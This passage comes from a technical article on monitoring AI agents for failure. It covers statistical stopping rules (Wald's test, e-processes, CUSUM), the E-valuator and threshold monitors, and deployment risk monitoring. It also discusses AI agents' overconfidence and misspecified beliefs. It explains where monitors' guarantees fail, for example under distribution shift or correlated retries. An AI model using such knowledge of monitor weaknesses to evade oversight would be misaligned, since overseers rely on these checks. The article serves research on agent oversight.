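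The agents' confidence at the halfway point scored better on command-line tasks, where they changed direction less often, than on SWE-bench Pro. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. This suggests that no single figure describes how well agents know they are failing.

### Newer models

Models released since the middle of 2026 are still overconfident. In August, Khaitan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. After they removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% but solved nine (10%) in nearly three weeks. Letting it choose the problems made overconfidence more likely, because it would tend to pick conjectures whose difficulty it had underestimated.

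Its estimates still ranked the conjectures usefully, with a discrimination of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 that it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. But there were only nine successes, and some relied on the same argument.

Models overestimate their success by less on easier work. Suvarna and colleagues reported that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on two sets of command-line tasks by 13 and 15 percentage points, while the small models they tested overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 8 to 16 points on medical questions, which don't require a long series of actions.

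These figures can't show whether overconfidence has shrunk overall since Gemini 3 Pro, whose gap was 55 points, because the studies use such different tasks. A model that usually succeeds has less room to be overconfident. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks in the easier set, so its gap there could not have exceeded 27 points. On the hardest problems, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's gap was 51 points.

The evidence that a separate assessment can help is stronger. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a controller assigns work to workers running on the same model and judges the results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote olympiad proofs, the workers' confidence in their own proofs scored 0.55, close to chance, while the controller's verdicts scored 0.88. The advantage was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on one benchmark GPT-5.5's controller was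 hardly better than its workers.

### What a confidence threshold can do

Suppose a harness supervises 100 runs, of which 30 would succeed, and stops the 50 with the lowest stated confidence. If discrimination is at chance, it will on average stop 35 failing runs and 15 that would have succeeded, the same as if it picked 50 runs at random. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width in failing and successful runs, a harness with a discrimination score of 0.58, which GPT-5.2-Codex got on finished patches, would stop about 37 failing runs and 13 good ones. With a score of 0.85, it would stop about 46 failing runs and 4 good ones.

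Correcting the average doesn't change these numbers. If the harness subtracts 40 points from every estimate and lowers its threshold by 40 points, it stops the same runs. If it keeps the original threshold, it stops more runs but doesn't choose them any better.

Becoming more cautious can help an agent that can already tell, to some extent, which tasks it will complete. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious without getting much better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

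In Li and colleagues' results, confidence was a weak signal of failure halfway through a run. Predicting failure whenever confidence was below 90% caught 96% of the failures, but only because it flagged nearly every run. Of the flagged runs, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the final step, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

In their experiments, restarting a research task when the agent's final confidence was low also produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent to rethink whenever its confidence dipped, and took a similar number of steps. Waiting until the end is reasonable when the agent is only reading web pages, but much less so when each failed attempt changes a customer's invoices.

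## How many failures are enough: sequential tests

A harness can also ignore the agent's confidence, record which attempts worked, and stop the agent once that record would be too unlikely if the agent's diagnosis were right. A *sequential test* does this formally. It updates the evidence after each observation and can stop after any of them, so nobody has to choose the number of attempts in advance.

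A slight variation on the billing example shows how such a test works. The wrong dates now appear on invoices for dozens of countries, each with its own time-zone rules. The agent still blames the time-zone function, but it has to write a separate patch for each country, so one success doesn't end the job. As before, a patch works 60% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 20% if it is wrong.

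### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald devised the best-known sequential test in the 1940s. It tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcomes so far if the diagnosis is wrong, divided by their probability if it is right. The ratio starts at 1. As before, each failure multiplies it by 2 (0.8/0.4). Each success divides it by 3 (0.6/0.2), because a success is three times as likely if the diagnosis is right. The harness rejects the diagnosis if the ratio reaches an upper threshold and accepts it if the ratio reaches a lower one. While the ratio is between the two, the agent makes another attempt.

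The thresholds follow from the error rates the designer will tolerate, which should depend on how much harm each error would do. Let α be the chance of rejecting a right diagnosis (a false alarm) and β the chance of accepting a wrong one (a missed failure). Every record that ends at an upper threshold *A* is at least *A* times as probable under a wrong diagnosis as under a right one. Together, these records have a probability of 1 − β if the diagnosis is wrong and α if it is right, so 1 − β is at least *A* × α, and *A* is at most (1 − β)/α. Wald used this maximum as the upper threshold. The same reasoning gives a lower threshold of β/(1 − α).

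With α at 5% and β at 10%, the upper threshold is 0.9/0.05, or 18, and the lower is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. Consecutive failures raise the ratio to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32, so the fifth crosses the upper threshold. Three consecutive successes reduce it to 1/27, which is below the lower threshold and clears the diagnosis.

One success among the failures delays the stop only slightly. If the agent fails twice, succeeds once and then keeps failing, the ratio goes 2, 4, 1.3, 2.7, 5.3, 10.7, 21.3, and the harness stops the agent at the sixth failure instead of the fifth. With two successes, the harness stops it at the eighth.

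On average, this test needs about nine attempts to reach a verdict if the diagnosis is wrong and about seven if it is right. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 13 to keep both error rates within the same limits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, if the attempts are independent, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer attempts on average, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

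Wald's formulas are approximate because they assume that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold. It usually overshoots, as when the fifth failure takes it from 16 to 32. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that Wald's thresholds guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than planned, so one of them can exceed its own limit. In the billing case both stay within their limits, at about 3.7% for false alarms and 6% for missed failures. A designer who needs a guarantee for each rate can use 1/α and β as the thresholds, which are 20 and 0.1 here. Five straight failures still cross the upper threshold.

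The test also doesn't account for how often the agent's diagnoses are wrong to begin with. If one in ten is wrong, the prior odds of a wrong diagnosis are 1 to 9. Five straight failures change them to 32 to 9, so the diagnosis is 78% likely to be wrong. Three more failures raise that to 97%.

The prior also affects the share of alarms that are false. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 900 would be right, and the test would wrongly reject 5% of those, or 45. It would also reject 90 of the 100 wrong diagnoses, so a third of all alarms would be false.

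### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A more familiar approach is to calculate a *p-value*, the probability of seeing at least this many failures if the diagnosis is right. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. This works if the harness waits for a fixed number of attempts and checks once.

Checking after every attempt raises the risk of stopping an agent whose diagnosis is right, because each check is another chance for bad luck to look significant. When the diagnosis is right, the chance that the first four attempts all fail is 2.6%, so a harness with a 5% limit would stop the agent after those four failures. If the agent avoids that, the harness could still stop it after five failures in six attempts, or six in eight. By the eighth attempt, the harness has stopped about 7% of agents with a right diagnosis, and by the twentieth about 10%, twice the intended rate.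 If it kept checking indefinitely, it would eventually reject every right diagnosis.

Scientists make the same mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

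Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They used a standard statistical bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. It stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. When they recalculated it as the data came in, more than 10% of runs soon had a false alarm. Dividing the 10% among all the checks corrects for this, but it makes each check so strict that the test takes much longer to detect a real problem.

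### Evidence as a bet

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid whenever one chooses to stop. The easiest way to understand it is as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the diagnosis is right, staking everything on each attempt. A failure doubles the money and a success leaves a third of it. If the diagnosis is right, the gambler's average return on each bet is

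0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

If the diagnosis is right, the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to gain from it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the average return is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 1.67, and the money tends to grow. The gambler's money always equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test.

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often a gambler can get rich from fair bets. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, imagine many gamblers who each start with 1 and quit if they reach 20. Because the bets are fair, no rule for quitting can raise their average wealth above 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those gamblers alone would bring the average above 1. So if the harness stops an agent when the evidence reaches 20, it stops at most 5% of agents whose diagnosis is right,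 however many attempts they make and however often it checks.

An e-process must never be negative, and its expected value under the hypothesis must be at most 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. That rule doesn't have to be chosen in advance. A supervisor can interrupt the agent when the evidence is at 16, then decide to allow two more attempts, and the 5% limit still holds. An e-process only measures the evidence against the diagnosis, which successes can reduce. Unlike Wald's test, it can't be used to accept the diagnosis.

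The guarantee doesn't require knowing either success rate exactly. If a right diagnosis succeeds 70% of the time instead of 60%, the average return falls to about 0.83, so the bet is worse than fair and false alarms become rarer. The 5% limit therefore holds whenever a right diagnosis succeeds at least 60% of the time. It also holds if the 20% success rate assumed for a wrong diagnosis is inaccurate, though the evidence then grows more slowly.

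Some bad guesses are much worse than others, though. If the designer assumes that a wrong diagnosis never succeeds, the fair bet pays 2.5 for a failure and nothing for a success. Four straight failures would then be enough, but one lucky success would reduce the evidence to zero, and later failures could not raise it again. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". They recommend spreading the money over several possible success rates, or estimating the rate from earlier attempts, as long as the gambler chooses each bet before seeing its outcome.

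### Judgment that goes bad midway

So far, the agent's diagnosis has been right or wrong from the start. Suppose instead that the agent patches 20 countries successfully, and then another team moves the date conversion for the remaining countries to a different part of the program. The agent keeps patching the time-zone function, but its patches now fail.

Wald's test would have ended after three successes, accepting the diagnosis. A harness that kept updating the ratio would do little better. Twenty successes would each divide the ratio by 3, bringing it to about one in 3.5 billion, and the agent would then have to fail about 36 times in a row before the ratio reached 18.

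CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", solves this by limiting how much credit an agent can build up. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in manufacturing. The version here adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = max(0, old total + log₂ of the latest likelihood ratio).

A failure adds 1 to the total and a success subtracts about 1.58. The harness raises the alarm when the total reaches 4.17, the logarithm of 18. After 20 successes the total is zero, so five straight failures are enough to raise the alarm. A wrong diagnosis still produces some successes, so on average the alarm comes about eight attempts after the change.

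The drawback of CUSUM is that it discards evidence in the agent's favor, so an unlucky streak will eventually cross the threshold even if the diagnosis stays right. Because a false alarm is certain eventually, statisticians measure the *average run length*, the average number of attempts before one occurs. In the billing case it is about 98, so an agent that makes ten attempts a day would be stopped for no good reason about once every ten days.

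An e-process can detect changes in a similar way. The harness starts a new test at every attempt, keeps the earlier ones running, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result by Gary Lorden that if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average number of attempts before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. With δ at 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 attempts, which is much weaker than a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm.

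### E-valuator: a test for agents' runs

Real agents' success rates aren't known in advance, and many tasks give no clear success or failure until the end. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) adapts sequential testing to this situation. It starts with the hypothesis that the current run will succeed and measures the evidence against it after every step.

The evidence comes from a *verifier*, a model that scores the run so far. For agents that use tools, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the probability of success after each tool call. For step-by-step reasoning, they used a model trained to judge whether each step was correct. The method accepts any scores, but it is useless if the verifier can't tell good runs from bad ones.

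If the harness stops every run with a low score, it may stop many that would have succeeded, even if the scores are well calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs score 0.5%, the remaining 1% score 50%, and both scores are accurate. Out of 10,000 runs, about 50 successes come from the low-scoring group and 50 from the high-scoring one. Stopping every run that scores below 1% would therefore stop about half of the runs that were going to succeed.

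E-valuator instead calculates a *density ratio*, which is how many times more probable a run's whole sequence of scores is among failed runs than among successful ones. This is a likelihood ratio like Wald's, but it treats the sequence as a whole, so the scores within a run don't have to be independent.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them from past runs with known outcomes. For each step, it trains a simple classifier to predict success from the scores so far. It then divides the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure. If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 40% chance of success, the odds of failure have risen from 2:3 to 3:2, so the ratio is 2.25.

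If the density ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would limit the false alarm rate to α. With an estimated ratio, the rate can exceed α, as it did on four of six datasets when Sadhuka and colleagues tried a variant of this threshold.

They therefore set the threshold with a second group of past runs. They record the highest ratio that each successful run reached at any step, then choose a threshold that only a small share of these peaks exceed, with a margin in case the sample was unrepresentative. Because of this margin, they need at least 59 successful runs to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With fewer, the method sets the threshold at infinity and never stops a run.

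The researchers tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions on medical and general knowledge. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, a limit of 40% gave these results:

| Rule for stopping a run | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
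| Estimated density ratio with a variant of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Even with a very loose limit of 40%, E-valuator missed more than a fifth of the failures. One likely reason is that the verifiers' scores were weak, with discrimination of only 0.59 to 0.70 across the six datasets.

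The savings were modest too. On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping runs early cut token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, a loss of about 14% of the correct answers. Competing methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. Still, stopping early makes sense only if the saved tokens are used for something useful. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest, as future work, using them for new attempts at the problems where the harness stopped a run.

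### A single threshold may do as well

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether the density ratio is useful enough to justify the extra work. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold using past runs with known outcomes, so that the share of good runs that trigger an alarm stays within a limit. One version keeps to the limit on average over possible sets of past runs, and a stricter version keeps to it with high probability.

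They compared these monitors with two versions of E-valuator on MATH problems. The agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The stricter simple monitor caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated version of E-valuator. The simple monitors also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. When the limit was low, the version of E-valuator with a threshold of 1/α caught more wrong solutions than the other monitors, but on Mistral-7B it exceeded limits of 5% and 10%.

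The researchers also monitored conversations and single replies for harmful content. E-valuator caught the largest share of harmful conversations, while the simple monitors caught the largest share of harmful replies. On average, the simple monitors again caught failures earlier in both datasets. This comparison slightly favors them because the average delay counts only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end of a run will have a longer average delay.

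These results seem to conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a calibrated threshold on raw scores caught less than half as many failures on HotpotQA as E-valuator did. The verifiers may explain the difference. On Mistral-7B's solutions, the monitors in Schirmer and colleagues' tests caught over 90% of the errors with a false-alarm limit of about 30%. One low score from a verifier that good is strong evidence, and the earlier scores add little, but combining scores helps when they are noisy. A designer with a strong verifier should probably start with the single threshold, which is easier to build and check.

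### Monitoring an agent across many tasks

E-valuator assesses one run at a time. Other tests track a deployed model's average error over many tasks, which can show that the model has become less reliable since its developers tested it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed such a test for cases where someone eventually learns the right answers. It calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment and a lower bound on its average error rate since then, which stays valid however often it is checked. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. It ignores changes in the tasks that don't increase errors, and it needs no assumption about how the tasks might change.

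Checking answers is often expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human-checked answers with many labeled by another model. It uses the human-checked answers to measure and correct the bias in the model's labels, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the labeling model is poor.

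In one experiment, a small language model received harder questions from step 200 onward. Its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the method using only human-checked answers raised it at about step 530. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment, because a long good record dilutes recent errors, as the 20 early successes did for the billing agent.

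In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) do without checked answers. They train a second model to estimate the first one's errors and track how often the estimate is high. The second model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it usually gives higher estimates to larger errors. But the guarantee assumes that harmless cases with high estimates don't become more common after deployment, which nobody can verify without checked answers.

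### Retries with a shared cause

Multiplying by 2 for each failure assumes that the attempts fail independently, but retries often fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test runner is broken for the whole session, which makes every patch fail. A right diagnosis then produces five straight failures about 11% of the time (0.9 × 0.4⁵ + 0.1), compared with 1% if the runner always works. A wrong diagnosis produces them about 39% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.6 instead of 32.

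The ratio peaks at 3.8 after four failures, well short of 18, and then falls to about 2 after ten, because a long run of failures increasingly suggests that the runner is broken. The agent would learn more from running one test that should always pass than from trying any number of further patches.

Ramdas and colleagues give the general rule that one can multiply the evidence from attempts that depend on each other only if each bet is fair given everything that happened before it. In this example, an agent that has the right diagnosis but has failed four times has an 89% chance of failing again, so a bet that pays double for a failure is far from fair.

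When nobody knows how the attempts are related, averaging their evidence is still valid if the number of attempts is fixed in advance. Five failures worth 2 each then count as 2 in total. This is very cautious, but it is close to correct for nearly identical patches, or for copies of one model that share a blind spot.

### Situations unlike the past runs

The false-alarm limit also depends on knowing how often an agent with a right diagnosis usually succeeds. If the billing program is harder than the agent's earlier projects, even a right diagnosis may lead to success only 50% of the time. The harness would still double the evidence for each failure, and with a threshold of 20 it would eventually stop about one in five agents with a right diagnosis, rather than one in twenty. If the success rate is 40%, it would eventually stop about four in five. In that case neither hypothesis is true,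 and none of the test's possible results would show this.

Calibrated thresholds have the same weakness. Sadhuka and colleagues' guarantee requires that the successful runs used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as the agent's later successful runs. A new model, a new kind of task or a change to the prompt can break that condition. The harness will then keep running without any warning that its 5% limit is no longer guaranteed, even though new situations are when an agent's judgment most needs checking.

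In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) try to avoid using any past runs. Their method tracks a signal while a model reasons, such as how long its provisional answer has stayed the same. One e-process grows when the signal is above its own recent average, and the model then commits to its answer. The other grows when the signal keeps falling, and the model then gives up. Because the method compares the signal only with its own past, the same settings work for different models and tasks.

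In tests with three models on four sets of mathematics problems, the method reached 57% accuracy with half the usual tokens, compared with 44% for the best rule calibrated on past runs. The models reached 73% when they used all their tokens. When the researchers calibrated that rule on one model and dataset and applied it to others, it performed substantially worse.

However, the guarantee limits only how often the method stops when the signal has no real tendency to rise or fall. A model can settle firmly on a wrong answer, and the signal will then rise just as it would for a right one. Only runs with known outcomes can connect a signal to success or failure, so Lee and colleagues' method, which doesn't need past runs, offers no guarantee about correctness.

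### A limit on false alarms is not a limit on missed failures

A low false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many failures a test catches, since a harness that never stops an agent has no false alarms. In short runs, a test may catch few failures. With a threshold of 20, the harness can stop the billing agent within five attempts only if all five fail, which happens with 33% of wrong diagnoses. With ten attempts, the harness catches 72% of them.

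A designer can limit missed failures instead. Schirmer and colleagues did this by using failed runs to set the alarm threshold so that the monitor missed only a chosen share of failures. Missed failures stayed within the limit, but a strict limit also caused the monitor to stop many good runs. False alarms were more common for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral-7B.

Some researchers write that E-valuator can control only false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues disagree, and suggest swapping the two hypotheses, so that the default assumption is that a run will fail and the test measures evidence that it will succeed. This would limit how many failing runs the harness clears by mistake. However, a good run would be cleared only once there was enough evidence of success, and a short run might end before then.

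Wald's test can limit both errors because it has no cap on the number of attempts. If the budget covers only five more patches, the harness usually has to give up one of the two limits.

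## When every explanation the agent considers is wrong: detecting a misspecified model

Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses, and with enough attempts it will choose one even if both are false. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses *misspecified* if none of them is true. An agent that starts from such a set can apply the rules of probability correctly and still become increasingly certain of a false hypothesis.

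Suppose the billing agent has to fix the invoices of 100 countries, in random order, with one patch for each. It considers only two possibilities: either its approach suits this program and 90% of its patches will work, or it doesn't and only 30% will. In fact, for 67 countries the fault is in the time-zone function, and the agent's patches work 90% of the time. The other 33 use an older template with a different fault, which changing the time-zone function can't fix. The agent's true success rate across all 100 countries is therefore about 60%.

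After 60 successes and 40 failures, each success is three times as likely under the 90% hypothesis (0.9/0.3), and each failure is seven times as likely under the 30% hypothesis (0.7/0.1). Together, the results favor 30% by 7⁴⁰/3⁶⁰, or about 150,000 to 1. An agent that began undecided is now almost certain that its patches work only 30% of the time, although 60% of them have worked so far. If the next 100 attempts split the same way, the odds will reach about 23 billion to 1.

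### Berk's theorem

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, in general, as observations accumulate, a Bayesian agent's belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth among those it considers, however bad they are. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to much larger sets of hypotheses.

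The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over outcomes as they really occur. In the example, it is 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.311 for the 90% hypothesis. The difference is 0.119, so confidence in the 30% hypothesis grows exponentially and without limit, with odds of about e^(0.119*n*) to 1 after *n* typical attempts.

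The closest hypothesis may still be a poor guide. Here the true rate is 30 percentage points from each hypothesis, and the agent favors 30% only because each failure is such strong evidence against 90%. If the true rate were 65%, the agent would become just as certain of 90%. At about 63.9%, the two hypotheses would be equally bad, and the odds would swing back and forth forever. Berk's paper includes an example in which belief never settles.

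More data won't help when every explanation the agent considers is wrong. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts this problem with a poor prior, whose influence fades as observations come in. The agent can't discover the problem by updating either, because it gave the truth a probability of zero and no evidence can raise that. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) considers adding a hypothesis that stands for "none of the above". But someone then has to guess how probable a failed patch would be if the explanation were something nobody had thought of, and that guess can change the results substantially.

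### Testing predictions against outcomes

The odds of 150,000 to 1 only compare the two hypotheses with each other, so they can't show that both are wrong. To check for that, the agent has to compare each hypothesis with the record. If 30% of patches work, 100 patches should produce about 30 successes, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Sixty successes is 6.5 standard deviations above that, and a result at least that high would occur about once in two billion tries. The record is therefore overwhelming evidence against the 30% hypothesis, even though it made the agent almost certain of it. The 90% hypothesis fits even worse, because 60 is 10 standard deviations below the expected 90 successes.

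*Posterior predictive checks* apply the same idea to more complicated models. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, and looks for ways the real data stand out from the simulated data. In an example from Gelman and Shalizi's work on American elections, their first model assumed that income affected voting equally in every state. Graphs of the survey results didn't match the model, so they let the effect vary and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in Mississippi than in Connecticut. They did this without calculating the probability that any of their models was true.

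A check can reveal a fault only if it tests the relevant feature of the data. Suppose the billing agent allows any success rate from 0 to 100%. It will settle near 60%, and its simulated totals will match the real one. But if every patch had a 60% chance, about 20 of the 33 countries with the older template should have been successes. None were, which is seven standard deviations too few. The agent will find this second fault if it compares the templates, but not if it checks only the total. Gelman and Shalizi say that passing a check is good evidence for a model only if the check would probably have failed had the model been wrong.

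Arbital's *Strictly confused* describes a test that doesn't require choosing a feature. It compares the probability a hypothesis assigns to the exact record with the probability it assigns to a typical record. Under the 30% hypothesis, the billing agent's record is about 100 billion times less probable than a typical one. But this test misses some obvious patterns. A fair coin is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of a hundred tosses, so the test would not count it as a surprise if the tosses kept alternating between two tails and two heads.

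An agent can test a whole class of hypotheses at once by checking whether even the best one fits. One way is to compare each hypothesis with a very broad alternative, such as "the success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely". This alternative makes the billing agent's record 27 million times more probable than the 30% hypothesis does, and the ratio for the 90% hypothesis is far larger. Since even the smaller ratio is so large, the agent can reject both hypotheses. The smallest ratio is an e-process against the class, so the harness can check it after every attempt.

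A simpler precaution is to change an assumption slightly and see whether the conclusion still holds. Jewson calls this *sensitivity analysis* and notes that if the results vary a lot, the analyst has to review the model. The billing agent's conclusion seemed certain, but it would fail this test badly. The agent had made up the 90% rate, and if it had compared 30% with 85% instead, the same 60 successes would have favored the higher rate by 2.4 to 1.

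None of these tests requires the agent to have a better explanation. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew by 1900 that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. An agent can likewise have good reason to stop relying on its diagnosis before it has another one.

### Learning more slowly

An agent that doubts its model can also learn less from each observation. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed how this can help in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated each data point by tossing a coin. On heads, *x* was a random number between −1 and 1, and *y* was random noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. The best prediction of *y* was always zero, and the simplest available model predicted this. But every model wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere.

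The exact zeros caused standard Bayesian updating to give more weight to complicated curves, even though the zeros lie on the line that the analysis should find. With more data, it moved to even more complicated curves and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen left the zeros out, it did very well.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power, η, called the *learning rate*. The agent updates as usual when η is 1 and doesn't learn at all when η is 0. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well beliefs based on earlier observations predict later ones. In this example it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than standard updating. It chooses a low rate only when the agent's beliefs fail to concentrate as they should, so a low rate is a sign that the model may be wrong.

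Slower learning worked here because a good hypothesis was available and the agent only had to avoid abandoning it. The billing agent has no good hypothesis. With η at 0.4, its odds after 100 attempts would be about 118 to 1 instead of 150,000 to 1, but they would still favor a false hypothesis. After 250 attempts, the odds would reach 150,000 to 1 anyway.

Choosing the learning rate is also difficult. In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing it with a posterior predictive check, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this can't work in one of the most common statistical models, a linear model with bell-shaped noise. If the noise level is known, the check gives the same result for every learning rate. If it is unknown and the analyst uses a standard prior, the learning rate the check selects is fixed before anyone sees the data. The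 paper also cites a result by McLatchie and colleagues that in large samples the learning rate hardly affects the model's predictions.

### When to abandon a framework

Economists have proposed several rules for when someone should abandon a model. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) describes an agent that assigns weights to several possible models and acts on the one with the highest weight. If an event's probability under that model was above some threshold, the agent updates within the model as usual. Otherwise, it goes back to the full list, updates all the weights, and switches to whichever model now has the highest weight.

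Ortoleva's example is an investor facing a financial crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investor gives 90% weight to a calm model, in which a crash has a 1% chance, and 10% to a turbulent model, in which it has a 20% chance. After a crash, the turbulent model's weight rises to 69%. With a threshold of 5%, the investor abandons the calm model and acts only on the turbulent one. With a threshold of 0.5%, the investor keeps the calm model, even though it is now less likely than the turbulent one.

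An agent that follows this rule violates Bayes' rule and exposes itself to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that the possible losses are small if the agent rarely changes models.

Applying Ortoleva's rule to the billing agent raises two problems. First, any exact sequence of 100 successes and failures is extremely improbable under either hypothesis, so the designer has to decide which events count as surprises, such as "at least 60 successes". Second, the agent can only choose from the hypotheses on its list. Sixty successes would make it reconsider the 30% hypothesis, but if the only alternative were 90%, it would choose 30% again.

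*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that abandons its model only for a better one. The agent tracks how many times more probable the record is under a rival model than under its own, and switches when that ratio passes a threshold. If someone suggested a 60% success rate to the billing agent, it would switch after about 16 typical attempts with a threshold of 20. Without that suggestion, it would keep the 30% hypothesis forever, because the only rival it knows is worse. A designer could therefore use surprise to decide when an agent should look for new explanations, and Ba's ratio to decide whether it should adopt one.

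A low threshold for switching makes it easier for an agent to abandon a wrong model, but it can also lead the agent to abandon a correct one because of bad luck. In an earlier version of the paper, Ba finds that if an agent can consider any number of rivals at once, it may abandon even the true model, because some rival will happen to fit the noise better. An agent that can invent fifty new diagnoses in a minute needs a much higher threshold than one that has thought of a single alternative.

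The agent could also respond gradually. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), an agent worries that none of its models is correct and hedges against that possibility. The worry fades while its models explain events well and grows when they don't. As a result, the agent's behavior can cycle, which Lanzani uses to study monetary policy.

### Which errors persist

Ba's main result is that an agent can keep a wrong model indefinitely, even when it compares that model with the correct one and has unlimited data. This can happen when the wrong model leads the agent to take actions whose results the model predicts perfectly. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Ba gives the example of investors so pessimistic about the stock market that they stay out of it and never see evidence that they are wrong. Extreme optimists, by contrast, buy shares and gradually learn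 what the market is like.

A wrong model can survive every possible rival only if the agent also starts out assigning enough probability, within the model, to the beliefs that sustain the equilibrium. That probability must exceed one divided by the switching threshold, so a threshold of 20 requires more than 5%. Otherwise the agent might switch models before it settles into the equilibrium.

An AI agent can get stuck in the same way by stopping too soon. Suppose the billing agent wrongly believes that it can't repair templates and hands every template fault to a person. Its record will contain no attempted repairs, so no test of that record can correct the belief. If it wrongly believed that it could repair templates, its failed attempts would provide evidence of the mistake. To find out whether an agent is handing over tasks it could do, a designer has to let it attempt some of them, choosing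 ones where a failure would do little harm.

Overconfidence can also persist when results depend on both a person's own ability and something they can't observe directly, such as a teammate's ability. In Ba's model, an overconfident person can blame disappointing results on the teammate. The billing agent might similarly blame the test runner or an unclear bug report. Ba finds that overconfidence persists against competing models under a wide range of conditions, while underconfidence tends to correct itself.

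*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020) assumes that each generation learns from the results of the previous one, and that models become more common when they lead to more successful actions. It finds that a model can explain the data better and still lead to worse actions. Someone who drops one false assumption but keeps others may overshoot the best action and get worse results than before, so the original error survives.

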